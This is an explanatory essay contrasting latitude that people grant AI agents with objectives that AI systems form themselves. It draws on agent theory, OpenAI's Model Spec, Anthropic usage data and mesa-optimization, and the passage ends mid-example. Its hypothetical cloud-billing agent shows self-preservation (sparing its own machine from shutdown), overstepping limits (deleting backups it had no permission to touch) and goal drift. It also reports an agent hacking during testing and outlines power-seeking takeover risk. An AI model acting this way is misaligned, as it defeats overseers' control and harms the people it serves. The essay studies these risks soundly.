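# Autonomy granted to AI systems versus goals the systems generate themselves

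## Two meanings of autonomy and the risk argument they bear on

"Autonomy" has two meanings in writing about artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system can be called autonomous because people let it work without checking with them, for example by requiring fewer approvals, granting it standing permissions, or letting it run for hours unwatched. It can also be called autonomous because it forms its own objectives. Writers easily switch between the two meanings, and a reader who hears that a company has made its AI product "more autonomous" may think the product now sets its own goals when the company has only removed a confirmation button.

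Confusing the two kinds of autonomy matters most in the argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe by pursuing objectives people do not endorse. Each kind bears on a different step of that argument.

### An agent that watches the cloud bill

Suppose a firm rents its computers from a cloud provider, which charges by the hour for each machine and by volume for storage. The bill keeps going over budget, so the finance manager sets up an AI system and tells it to keep the monthly bill under $40,000.

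The core of the system is a model, a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text, takes text as input and produces text as output. By itself the model can suggest savings but can't act on them. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop, stores notes and connects tools. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how it wants its models to behave, describes one pass through this loop. The model produces a message addressed to a tool, the tool runs, and its response is added to the conversation as a new message. The software then calls the model again, and the loop repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn. For the cloud bill, the tools might be the billing dashboard and the controls that start and stop machines. Together, these parts make up an agent, an AI model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it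 takes actions toward a goal.

Keeping the bill under $40,000 is an assigned goal, meaning one that a developer, deployer or user gave the system. The manager did not say how to reach it, so the agent sets itself subgoals, which are steps toward another goal. It finds and stops idle machines and moves old files to cheaper storage. But it would be odd to call these the agent's own goals in any deep sense, since each one serves the budget and would have no purpose if the manager dropped the budget.

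In one variation on the example, the manager approves every shutdown in January, but by June the agent stops machines overnight and reports in the morning. The firm has given it more latitude, which is what people allow an AI system to do without asking them: its permissions, the length of its runs, and the choices left to it. The goal is still $40,000. In another variation, the manager keeps approving every shutdown, but the agent always leaves the machine it runs on off the list of candidates, because training happened to produce a tendency to keep itself running. Keeping itself running is an unassigned objective, an aim the system pursues that nobody gave it. The agent has this objective even though its latitude has not grown.

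Breaking a limit is not by itself evidence that an agent has an unassigned objective, though people tend to read it that way. Say the agent deletes the firm's backups, which it had no permission to touch, because backups cost money. It has overstepped its latitude to serve the goal it was given. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, a news report, gives a similar description of a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. It presents the incident as a case of models bypassing safeguards "while pursuing assigned goals". That is a reporter's interpretation and does not establish what drove the agent, but if it is correct, this agent also broke limits in pursuit of an assigned goal.

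### How agent theory drew the line

Researchers on software agents made the distinction decades before language-model agents existed. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for autonomy in cognitive agent architecture*, argued that autonomy is a relation between a system and what it is autonomous from, whether environmental stimuli or other agents. He then separated executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. His lecture slides *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) explain the difference. An agent may be autonomous from someone in realizing a given goal, and this may be true only for some goals or in some contexts. In what Castelfranchi considers the deeper form, the agent has its own goals.

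The slides also contain a definition that helps with the cloud agent. Castelfranchi calls it goal adoption, and writes it as

(Goal-adopt x y p) = (R-Goal x p (BEL x (Goal y p))).

Agent x adopts y's goal p when x has p as a goal because x believes that y has it. "R-Goal" marks a goal that is relative to a belief, so it lasts only while the belief does. As a rough test, if the manager cancels the budget and the agent knows it, an agent that had merely adopted her goal stops cutting costs. An agent that continues has come to hold the goal in some other way, even though its content matches the goal she typed in.

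Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe's *Autonomy* uses a different pair of terms, variable and generative autonomy. Variable autonomy comes in degrees. An employer gives an employee more freedom the more she trusts him to do a task correctly, and designers could adjust a software agent's freedom in the same way. The paper cites a scheme by the researchers Barber and Martin that measures an agent's share in a decision, an idea close to today's scales of autonomy levels. An agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, one that decides jointly has less the more others take part, and one that only carries out commands has none. Luck and colleagues think it is difficult to know when to adjust an agent's autonomy. Someone has to decide how often to check the agent's performance, or let the agent judge when to ask for help.

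Generative autonomy is the ability to generate one's own goals. In the SMART framework, a system either has this ability or does not. The framework counts a thing as an agent if it serves somebody's goal, including a goal adopted from another agent. But goals have to start somewhere, or the chain of adoption would run back forever. The framework therefore reserves the word "autonomous" for agents that generate goals from motivations, meaning standing desires or preferences. Greed, for example, does not specify any state of affairs to bring about, but it can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank.

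By that definition, the cloud agent is not autonomous if all its goals trace back to the manager's instruction, no matter how many nights it works alone. An agent with its own goals is still autonomous even if it needs someone's approval to achieve them. Luck and colleagues state explicitly that an agent can have generative autonomy and still depend on others.

Neither pair of terms fits present-day systems exactly. Executive and variable autonomy concern how far an agent gets without help, which depends on its skill as well as its permissions, whereas latitude covers only what people allow. The other mismatch is more important. Motivations in SMART may be innate, so an agent can generate its own goals without having chosen what drives it. This leaves a wide range of goals between those that somebody assigned and self-chosen final goals, which the system adopts by its own reflection and pursues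 for their own sake. One kind is the trained-in objective, an aim that training left in the model, whether or not anyone intended it. The cloud agent's tendency to spare its own machine would be an example, since nobody assigned it and the agent did not arrive at it by reflection.

### Two rules in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's document distinguishes the two meanings with unusual clarity. Each principle in it has a level of authority, and no developer or user can override principles at the highest level, "root". The version of 27 October 2025 has two relevant root-level rules.

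"Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy" covers how much latitude an assistant (OpenAI's usual word for what others call an agent) has. OpenAI starts from the practical point that users don't want to confirm every step of a long task. The user and the assistant must therefore share a clear understanding of which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause and ask. If a step outside this scope seems to be in the user's best interest, the assistant must request a wider scope before taking it. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope. The assistant may not hack, deceive, acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify itself unless instructions explicitly authorize it, and any sub-agents work under the same scope.

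OpenAI proposes recording scopes in a form that software can enforce and auditors can check, with fields for permitted tools, expiry time and maximum cost. The finance manager's scope might list the billing dashboard and the switches for test machines, exclude the backups, and expire at the end of the month. It should not be too narrow, because OpenAI warns that users who must confirm trivial actions get into the habit of confirming everything, which would defeat the purpose of asking them.

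"No other objectives" deals with where goals come from. The assistant "may only pursue goals entailed by applicable instructions". It must not adopt others, such as revenue for OpenAI or other model providers; aims that benefit the model, such as self-preservation, evading shutdown, or accumulating computing power, data and credentials; or enforcing law or morality. It may take such things into account only where they are strictly instrumental to carrying out its instructions. The rule also covers benevolent goals, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously.

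People can agree to widen the assistant's scope, but a wider scope never lets it add an objective of its own. If the manager tells the cloud agent to buy more machines, buying machines becomes an assigned goal, and "No other objectives" does not forbid it because the goal came from the manager.

This makes "No other objectives" much harder to check than the limit on scope. An agent that keeps its machine running until it has finished the monthly report complies with the rule, while one that keeps the machine running in order to stay on breaks it. For most of the month, both would leave the same entries in the log. A deleted backup, by contrast, shows up as a breach of scope whatever the reason for it.

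OpenAI has since revised the document. The latest revision, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganizes it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI wants models to exercise good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. This gives models more latitude, but the revision also adds a firmer limit. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new text with the version of 18 August, describes a new root-level principle that requires models to cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, replace or stop them. Models must also not interfere with human control of future models. The August version already barred models from aiming to evade shutdown, but had no separate section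 on cooperating with oversight.

The same revision moved the rule on side effects from root to user level, so users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regretted this, though he judged the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He also objected that OpenAI's list of risks now replaces "misaligned goals" and "execution errors" with a single category of failures that originate with the model. He is right that something is lost, but the "misaligned goals" category was already mixed. OpenAI's example of a misaligned goal was an assistant that deletes all the files when asked to clean up a desktop. That assistant has misunderstood an assigned goal and need not have any other goal.

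### The risk argument in five steps

The argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe by pursuing objectives people do not endorse has five steps:

1. AI systems become able to plan capably, over long stretches and in the real world.
2. Some of these systems pursue objectives that people do not endorse.
3. Most such objectives are served by gaining power and avoiding interference.
4. The systems are in a position to act on this.
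5. People fail to correct them.

All five have to hold for the conclusion to follow, so someone who doubts the argument needs to break it in only one place.

Step 3 is the least obvious. Almost any objective is easier to reach with more money, computing power and access, and harder to reach if people switch the system off or change its goal. A capable planner would therefore tend to adopt gaining power and protecting itself as subgoals. The model-enhancing aims that OpenAI bars under "No other objectives" are a reasonable list of such subgoals.

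The origin of a system's goals bears on step 2. If systems only ever pursued goals that people had assigned, and pursued them as people meant them, the step would depend entirely on people assigning bad goals. OpenAI does not claim that its models meet this condition. Its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and one reason OpenAI gives is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave in unintended ways in situations that differ from training. A rule against other objectives sets a target for training but does not show that the trained model has none. Step 2 requires only an objective that people do not endorse, whether the system chose it, absorbed it in training, or got it from a careless instruction.

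Latitude affects steps 4 and 5. A cloud agent that can only read the bill can't do much harm, whatever goal it pursues, while one that can buy, start and stop machines can do more. Each approval the manager drops also removes a chance for a person to notice that something has gone wrong and correct it. OpenAI's limits on access work against step 4, and the shutdown timer and the new principle on oversight work against step 5. These limits are useful even if "No other objectives" has failed, as long as the agent follows them or the software around it enforces them.

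Step 1 concerns capability and does not directly involve either kind of autonomy. They are connected indirectly, through the trust that Luck and colleagues describe. The manager stops requiring her approval because the agent has done good work on the bill for six months. From that record she can infer a good deal about its competence but much less about its objectives, since an agent with an unassigned objective would have done the same good work as long as that objective did not conflict with the budget.

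## How people grant an AI system latitude

The finance manager gave her cloud agent more latitude when she stopped requiring her approval for its shutdowns. She also decides which actions the agent may take, how long it runs before it reports back, how much of the plan she leaves to it, what starts a run, and who checks the result. She can change any of these settings without changing the others. Two products both sold as "autonomous" may therefore have little in common. One may work all night with permission only to read the bill, while the other can cancel contracts but needs approval each time.

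### The settings on the cloud agent

The tightest setting requires a person to approve each action. If the agent proposes to stop a machine, the manager accepts or refuses. This gives her full control only if she reads the proposals. Anthropic's product announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action. When Claude showed them a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time.

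Most of the proposed actions were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, so people guarding their own systems may do better. But the stakes were the same throughout each session, so they don't explain the decline. The testers seem to have fallen into the habit of confirming everything, which OpenAI warns about in its Model Spec. A manager who approves forty shutdowns a day may unintentionally be giving her agent almost as much latitude as one who has dropped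 approvals altogether.

Standing permissions replace the individual clicks with a rule, such as one that lets the agent stop test machines but not touch the backups. A broader rule grants the agent more latitude, and people can easily write one that is broader than it looks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some kinds of shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) without asking. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% had rules that allow anything written in a general programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice to allowing any command.

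Permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) distinguish how much an agent does without people from what it can see and affect, which they call agency. Their scale of agency runs from reasoning about supplied text, through read-only access to outside sources, to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. Human approval does not make an action easier to undo, so if an agent deletes the backups, they are lost whether or not a manager approved the deletion.

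Safin and Balta argue that designers have to choose an agent's checks and permissions together. The less people check the agent's work, the fewer chances they have to correct errors, and the more they should confine it to what it can handle reliably. A cloud agent that only posts warnings to a dashboard can reasonably run without approvals, while one that signs three-year contracts probably shouldn't. Both checks and permissions count as latitude here because people set them.

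The length of a run is a separate setting from approval, but the two are tied in practice. An agent that must ask before every shutdown can't work through the night unless the manager stays up to approve each one. If she drops the approval requirement, she can still limit the run by time or spending.

### Open delegation

The manager could tell her agent to stop six particular machines at 7 p.m., or she could tell it to keep the bill under $40,000. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), built a theory around this difference. In their account a client delegates a task to a contractor, and the task is a pair

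x = (α, g),

where α is an action and g is the state of the world that results from it. In closed delegation the client specifies the task completely and expects only execution. In open delegation she hands over a result to be achieved, or some abstract action, and leaves the plan to the contractor. Most real requests fall somewhere between the two.

Falcone and Castelfranchi think there is a deeper reason for open delegation than convenience for clients who are busy or lack the skill to plan. The client often can't specify the action because the right one depends on local, up-to-date knowledge that she doesn't have. The manager doesn't know which machines will be idle next Tuesday, but the agent will be able to see that on the day.

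In open delegation, the contractor has to find a plan as well as carry it out, and sometimes has to choose between several. If the client has delegated only part of a larger plan, the two may end up carrying out a plan that neither knows in full. For example, a manager might know about a product launch on the 20th that her AI agent doesn't, while the agent has moved half the test machines to a cheaper region without her noticing.

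Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Most users, then, seem to do most of the planning themselves and delegate the details.

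Claude also took more actions per prompt when users left more of the decisions to it. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. This is a correlation, and larger tasks might lead to both more delegation and longer runs, but a person who hands over the plan plausibly has fewer reasons to interrupt.

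### Who starts the run and who checks the result

The manager can start each run herself, have a schedule start it, or let the agent judge when to start. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the last arrangement *motu proprio* initiative, from the Latin for "of one's own accord". The agent already has the task and decides when to carry it out. Falcone and Castelfranchi also distinguish conditions that the manager spells out from those she leaves open. "If the bill passes $35,000, stop the test machines" states the condition, whereas "stop the test machines if necessary" leaves the agent to work out what counts as necessary.

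If an agent working on a manager's budget shuts down twenty machines on Sunday night without being prompted, it is still pursuing her goal, because she has delegated only the timing.

Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities for who checks whether completed work succeeded. The client can check it herself, delegate the check to the contractor, delegate it to a third agent, or give it up so that nobody checks. For the cloud agent, this would mean that the manager reads the provider's invoice, the agent reports its own savings, an auditor looks at the accounts, or everyone assumes that things are fine. The second arrangement takes little effort, but the manager then depends on the same system for both the work and the evidence that it was done properly.

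### Help that goes beyond the request

Contractors sometimes do more than the client asked, or something different. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat this as another form of initiative and distinguish several levels of help. The table applies these levels to a case in which the manager asks the agent to stop six test machines overnight to save money.

| Level of help | What the agent does |
|---|---|
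| Literal help | Stops the six machines |
| Overhelp | Stops the six machines and another idle one that the manager overlooked |
| Critical help | Achieves the saving differently, by switching the six machines to a cheaper type |
| Critical overhelp | Switches the six machines and the overlooked one to a cheaper type |
| Hyper-critical help | Leaves the machines running because a customer demonstration needs them in the morning |

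In the last case the agent serves an interest that the manager hadn't taken into account, without performing the action or fully achieving the result she wanted. She may be grateful, or annoyed because the change upsets another part of her plan or because the agent wasn't entitled to make it. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most such conflicts to be settled quickly, since the contractor is trying to help and the client usually expects some initiative. But they accept, as a trade-off, that the more intelligent and autonomous the contractor is, the more likely it is to do something other than exactly what the client delegated.

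None of this requires self-interest on the agent's part, partly because Falcone and Castelfranchi exclude the contractor's own goals from their analysis, as they say twice. They distinguish executive autonomy, where the agent only carries out a complete plan; planning autonomy, where it chooses the plan; and goal autonomy, where it may have or find goals. They then analyze delegation without goal autonomy. Their theory therefore describes latitude well, but the manager can't use it to determine whether her agent kept the machines on for the demonstration or because of some trained-in tendency to keep machines running.

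One definition of goal autonomy is based on what the agent "is allowed" to do. This works for an employee whose boss lets him choose his own projects, but it works poorly for a goal that nobody assigned, because training can leave a model with a goal that nobody allowed.

### Five levels, from operator to observer

More recent work often puts autonomy on a single scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Its scale has five levels, each named after the user's remaining role.

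To show that the levels don't depend on the model, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same. The user always asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT appeared.

1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarizes reports and completes code on request.
2. **Collaborator.** User and agent draft a plan together and divide the tasks. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
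3. **Consultant.** The agent leads the planning and the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert advice. The user can comment and request changes but can't take direct control.
4. **Approver.** The agent shows its plan without waiting for comments. It turns to the user only when it can't get past an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs approval for a consequential action.
5. **Observer.** The agent deals with every obstacle by itself. The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

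Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a simple one that does calculations in the background all day has high autonomy. They seem right that developers can choose the two separately, and their example supports this, since only the arrangements around the model change from level to level. Their conclusion is less convincing about what developers would sensibly choose, because a developer who puts a weak model at level 5 and gives it a hard task will mostly get bad reports.

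The measure of autonomy that Feng and colleagues propose also depends on capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it fails, a user gives it the kind of help an approver would give, then the kind a consultant would give, and so on until it succeeds. If a developer put a better model into the same software, with the same permissions and the same rules on when to ask, the agent might rise from level 3 to level 5 although nobody had granted it more latitude. The test measures how much latitude an agent can use successfully, which is worth knowing, but not the design decision that Feng and colleagues set out to measure.

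The same ambiguity appears in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, which treats autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance. The survey distinguishes autonomy from having goals, since it lists goal-directed behavior, which includes forming objectives, separately. But an agent can have this capacity even if nobody lets it act without guidance, whereas latitude has to be granted.

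A single scale also hides some of the settings. If the cloud agent discusses its plan with the manager on Monday and then works alone until Friday, it is at level 3 for an hour and close to level 5 for the rest of the week. User inattention can move an agent up the scale without any change to its design. Feng and colleagues ask how developers can prevent approvals at level 4 from becoming rubber stamps, but leave the question open. They also ask whether a misaligned agent could take advantage of a disengaged user to gain more autonomy. The testers' approval of dangerous commands suggests that at least the first worry is realistic.

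### How much latitude users grant in practice

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026. It analyzes complete sessions in Claude Code and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. The API sample covers thousands of customers but shows each call in isolation. The whole sessions all come from one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

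Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in a single turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Almost every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly stable, so the growth occurred in a very small share of use. Anthropic focuses on the longest turns because they come from the most ambitious uses.

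Users changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and start watching for trouble, which would mean they are still overseeing the agent.

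That is plausible, but other things could contribute. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the product's default settings pushed beginners towards approving each action. People who dislike the agent's work are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from dissatisfied users leaving rather than from individual users trusting the agent more.

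The API sample is consistent with people supervising difficult work less closely at each step. Some human involvement was visible in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Across the sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it often reported human involvement where there was none, so the true level of oversight is probably lower. But some of the riskiest calls were probably tests with no real consequences, and customers may have had reviews that Anthropic couldn't see.

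### Longer runs without a new model

The length of the longest turns rose smoothly across model releases. If it depended only on the model's capability, it would have jumped with each release and stayed flat in between. Anthropic therefore concludes that something that changes between releases also contributed. The company suggests that heavy users came to trust the agent, that they gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the software around the model improved.

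The inference is not conclusive, because users don't all switch to a new model on the day it comes out and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, both of which would make any jump look more gradual. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of latitude, because a faster model can do the same work in less time. The smooth rise supports the claim that capability alone doesn't determine how long people let an agent run, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from trust.

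After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. This also suggests that their length depends on more than capability, since the models are unlikely to have become less capable. Anthropic offers two possible explanations. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. These are only hypotheses, but both attribute the decline to who was using the agent and for what.

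Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It cites its own staff's use of Claude Code, where the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff granted more latitude and got better results, though the models and the software may also have improved over those months. Anthropic also compares its turn lengths with estimates of how long a task models can complete, made by METR, an evaluation organization. Anthropic concedes that those estimates measure how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs, so the difference between the two numbers isn't the size of the overhang. The evidence makes some overhang likely but doesn't show how large it is.

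If there is an overhang, a company can reduce it by changing a default. Anthropic made such a change on 14 August 2026 for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans, unless users had already chosen another setting. An automated check now reviews each action in place of the user and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. Users didn't have to develop any trust in the agent, since the new default could take effect without them changing their settings.

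Many users had already gone further on their own. Before the change, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and the share of command-line users with standing permission rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. These later figures measure permission settings, not how long turns last, so they don't show whether the longest turns have started growing again. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions doesn't show this either, because it leaves out non-interactive use, which the company describes as a substantial share of activity. Such use presumably includes many of the runs with the most latitude.

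### Autonomy and objectives in law

Legal definitions of an AI system treat autonomy and objectives as separate things. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) quote the definition in Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act. It covers machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infer from their input how to generate outputs. A summary of the guidelines by AOC, a Catalan public body, explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of action". The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

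The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses very similar wording in its *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which also refers to explicit or implicit objectives and to systems that vary in their levels of autonomy. An earlier version described the objectives as "human-defined", but the OECD removed those words when it revised the definition. The removal could be read as an admission that AI systems now set their own goals.

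The OECD's explanation of the new text suggests otherwise. According to the OECD, an AI system's objectives, even implicit ones, can always be traced to a human who started its development, although some systems can develop implicit sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems. The OECD defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated autonomy to it and automated a process. Apart from the reference to learning, this definition is close to latitude, and it explicitly makes autonomy something people grant.

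But an objective can trace back to a person who never wanted it. Even the cloud agent's tendency to keep its own machine running would trace back to the people who trained the model, so the OECD's statement can be true of a system with objectives that nobody assigned. The phrase "implicit objectives" can cover both an aim that a developer built in without stating it and one that training produced by accident.

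## Where an AI system's objectives come from

The OECD traces an AI system's objectives back to a person, but that doesn't explain how the system came to have them. Objectives can have five origins, and the agent that watches the cloud bill could have an objective from each.

| Origin | What the cloud agent pursues | How it came to pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | A monthly bill under $40,000 | The manager typed it in |
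| Subgoal under an open task | A list of machines that stand idle at weekends | The agent needs the list to cut the bill |
| Trained in | Keeping its own machine running | Training left a tendency that nobody intended |
| Goal drift | As few running machines as possible, even when many small ones would cost less | Its notes kept the machine count and lost the reason for it |
| Self-chosen | Lower electricity use in data centers, for its own sake | It reflected on what was worth pursuing and settled on this |

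The last three rows are unassigned objectives, and the last one is hypothetical because philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could do this at all. But aims that developers train into a model on purpose, such as not lying to users, are assigned, even though they come from training instead of an instruction.

An objective's content doesn't show where it came from. "Keep this machine running" could appear in any row of the table. The agent might have this objective because of its training, an unfinished report, an order from the manager, or an outdated note from the day of a failed restart. In principle, it might even have concluded that its own operation was valuable. The manager would see a difference between these cases only if something changed, for example if she dropped the budget and told the agent to shut down.

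### Tasks the agent proposes for itself

An AI system that thinks up its own tasks may still be pursuing goals that people gave it. Self-driving laboratories, for example, propose hypotheses because their builders wanted them to. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) describes these laboratories as robotic platforms joined to an AI system that generates hypotheses, designs experiments to test them, and uses the results to generate new hypotheses. Such a laboratory can work for a long time without human feedback, and it can test hypotheses that no person has thought of. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil nevertheless hold that people still prescribe what the system does and how.

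The finance manager could set up something similar by telling her agent, "Every Monday, think of a saving we haven't tried, and try it." One Monday the agent decides to move the nightly reports to a cheaper region. Nobody at the firm had thought of that, but she had asked the agent to propose savings, and the proposals should stop if she withdraws the instruction.

An agent can act without a specific instruction and still serve a delegated goal. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, imagines an assistant that, with its user's consent, hears a colleague ask the user for a revised report by Friday. The user agrees, and neither of them says anything to the assistant. It sees that Friday is already full, reserves time earlier in the week and drafts an outline, but leaves sending the report to the user. Ferreira calls this behavior proactive because no instruction prompted it,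 but it still serves a standing commitment to look after the user's obligations, which the user made part of the assistant's job.

Tasks that a system proposes for itself become a problem when they lose their connection to the goal they were meant to serve. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) cites Sloman, a researcher on computational models of the mind, who observed that sometimes "a mere subgoal comes to be valued as an end" and attributed this to a loss of information about the reason for the subgoal.

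His explanation fits language-model agents well, although it long predates them. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long run the scaffold may replace old material with notes. Suppose the cloud agent writes down "keep fewer than 30 machines running" but omits the reason, which is that this saves money at current prices. When the provider changes its prices, the agent may go on minimizing the number of machines while the bill rises. This is goal drift, and it can happen without any change to the model. Ferreira describes a related failure in chains of agents, where each handover can compress the context and the agents can end up with different versions of the task.

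### How motivations generate goals

Luck and d'Inverno's 1998 paper explains how an agent in the SMART framework could generate goals from its motivations. Each motivation is a triple

⟨m, v, b⟩,

where m is the kind of motivation, v is a number for its strength, and b records whether the strength is fixed or variable. Hunger, for example, has a variable strength that rises when the agent goes without food and falls when it eats. A designer can require a motivation to pass some threshold before the agent acts on it, or let the strongest motivation take control.

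The agent also has a repository of known goals, the "goalbase". It estimates how much each possible set of goals from the repository would do for its motivations, given the goals it already has. It then adopts the set gs with the greatest effect:

effect(gs) ≥ effect(os) for every set os ⊆ goalbase,

goals′ = goals ∪ gs.

Here goals′ is the agent's new set of goals. The agent similarly drops the set of goals whose removal most benefits its motivations.

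Suppose a designer built the cloud agent this way, with thrift at a fixed strength of 5 and caution at a strength that starts at 1 and rises by 2 after each outage. At first thrift is stronger, so the agent stops idle machines. After three outages caution reaches 7, and the agent takes the goal "keep a spare machine on" from its repository. The manager never assigned that goal, and it may even work against the budget. But the agent didn't choose to be cautious, because the designer built in both the caution and the rule that strengthens it.

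*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) describes a robot on a car production line with three motivations: achievement, hunger and self-preservation. The robot normally generates the goal of attaching tires to cars. If its power runs low, it may replace that goal with recharging, and if it is about to overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing. Luck and d'Inverno consider the robot autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them. However, they define the robot's "achievement" as attaching tires to cars, which is what the factory's operators want it to do.

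A chain of adopted goals ends at an agent's motivations, but those motivations also come from somewhere. In the 1998 paper, they form a fixed range that the agent can be regarded as having innately. A designer or a training process has to put them into an artificial agent, and somebody or something also has to fill the repository. Evolution did much the same for animals. If a goal counted as an agent's own only when it had no outside cause, people wouldn't have goals of their own either, since they don't choose to feel hunger.

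"Own" therefore has to mean something else. One option, drawn from Castelfranchi's definition of goal adoption, is that a goal is the agent's own if the agent would keep it whether or not it believed somebody else wanted it. By this standard, the cloud agent's tendency to spare its own machine counts as the agent's own, even though training put it there.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest a different standard, authenticity. An agent's action is authentic if it relates back to what that individual agent has experienced and learned over time. In 2024 they judged that the language models of the day were not yet agents in this sense. The cloud agent has no individual history when the firm installs it, so its trained-in tendency wouldn't count as authentic. A goal it acquired by drift has a better claim to authenticity because it grew out of this agent's own work, though one could also regard the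 faulty notes as a distorting influence. Authenticity may be a good guide to whether people should treat a system as an individual, but Castelfranchi's idea is more useful for predicting what happens when the manager changes her mind, because it directly concerns whether the agent's goal depends on hers.

### How training can leave an objective nobody intended

Developers shape a neural network's behavior by choosing a measure of success and running a training algorithm that adjusts the network until it scores well, rather than by writing the behavior line by line. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that this process leaves open what the network itself is trying to achieve, if anything.

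"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers probably aren't optimizers either. But training could produce a network that does its own search, because searching is a good way to do the task. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. The training algorithm selects networks by the base objective, which the programmers specify. The network then selects its outputs by a mesa-objective that the programmers didn't specify and that only had to produce good results in training.

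Their example is an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Two objectives fit the training equally well:

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise.

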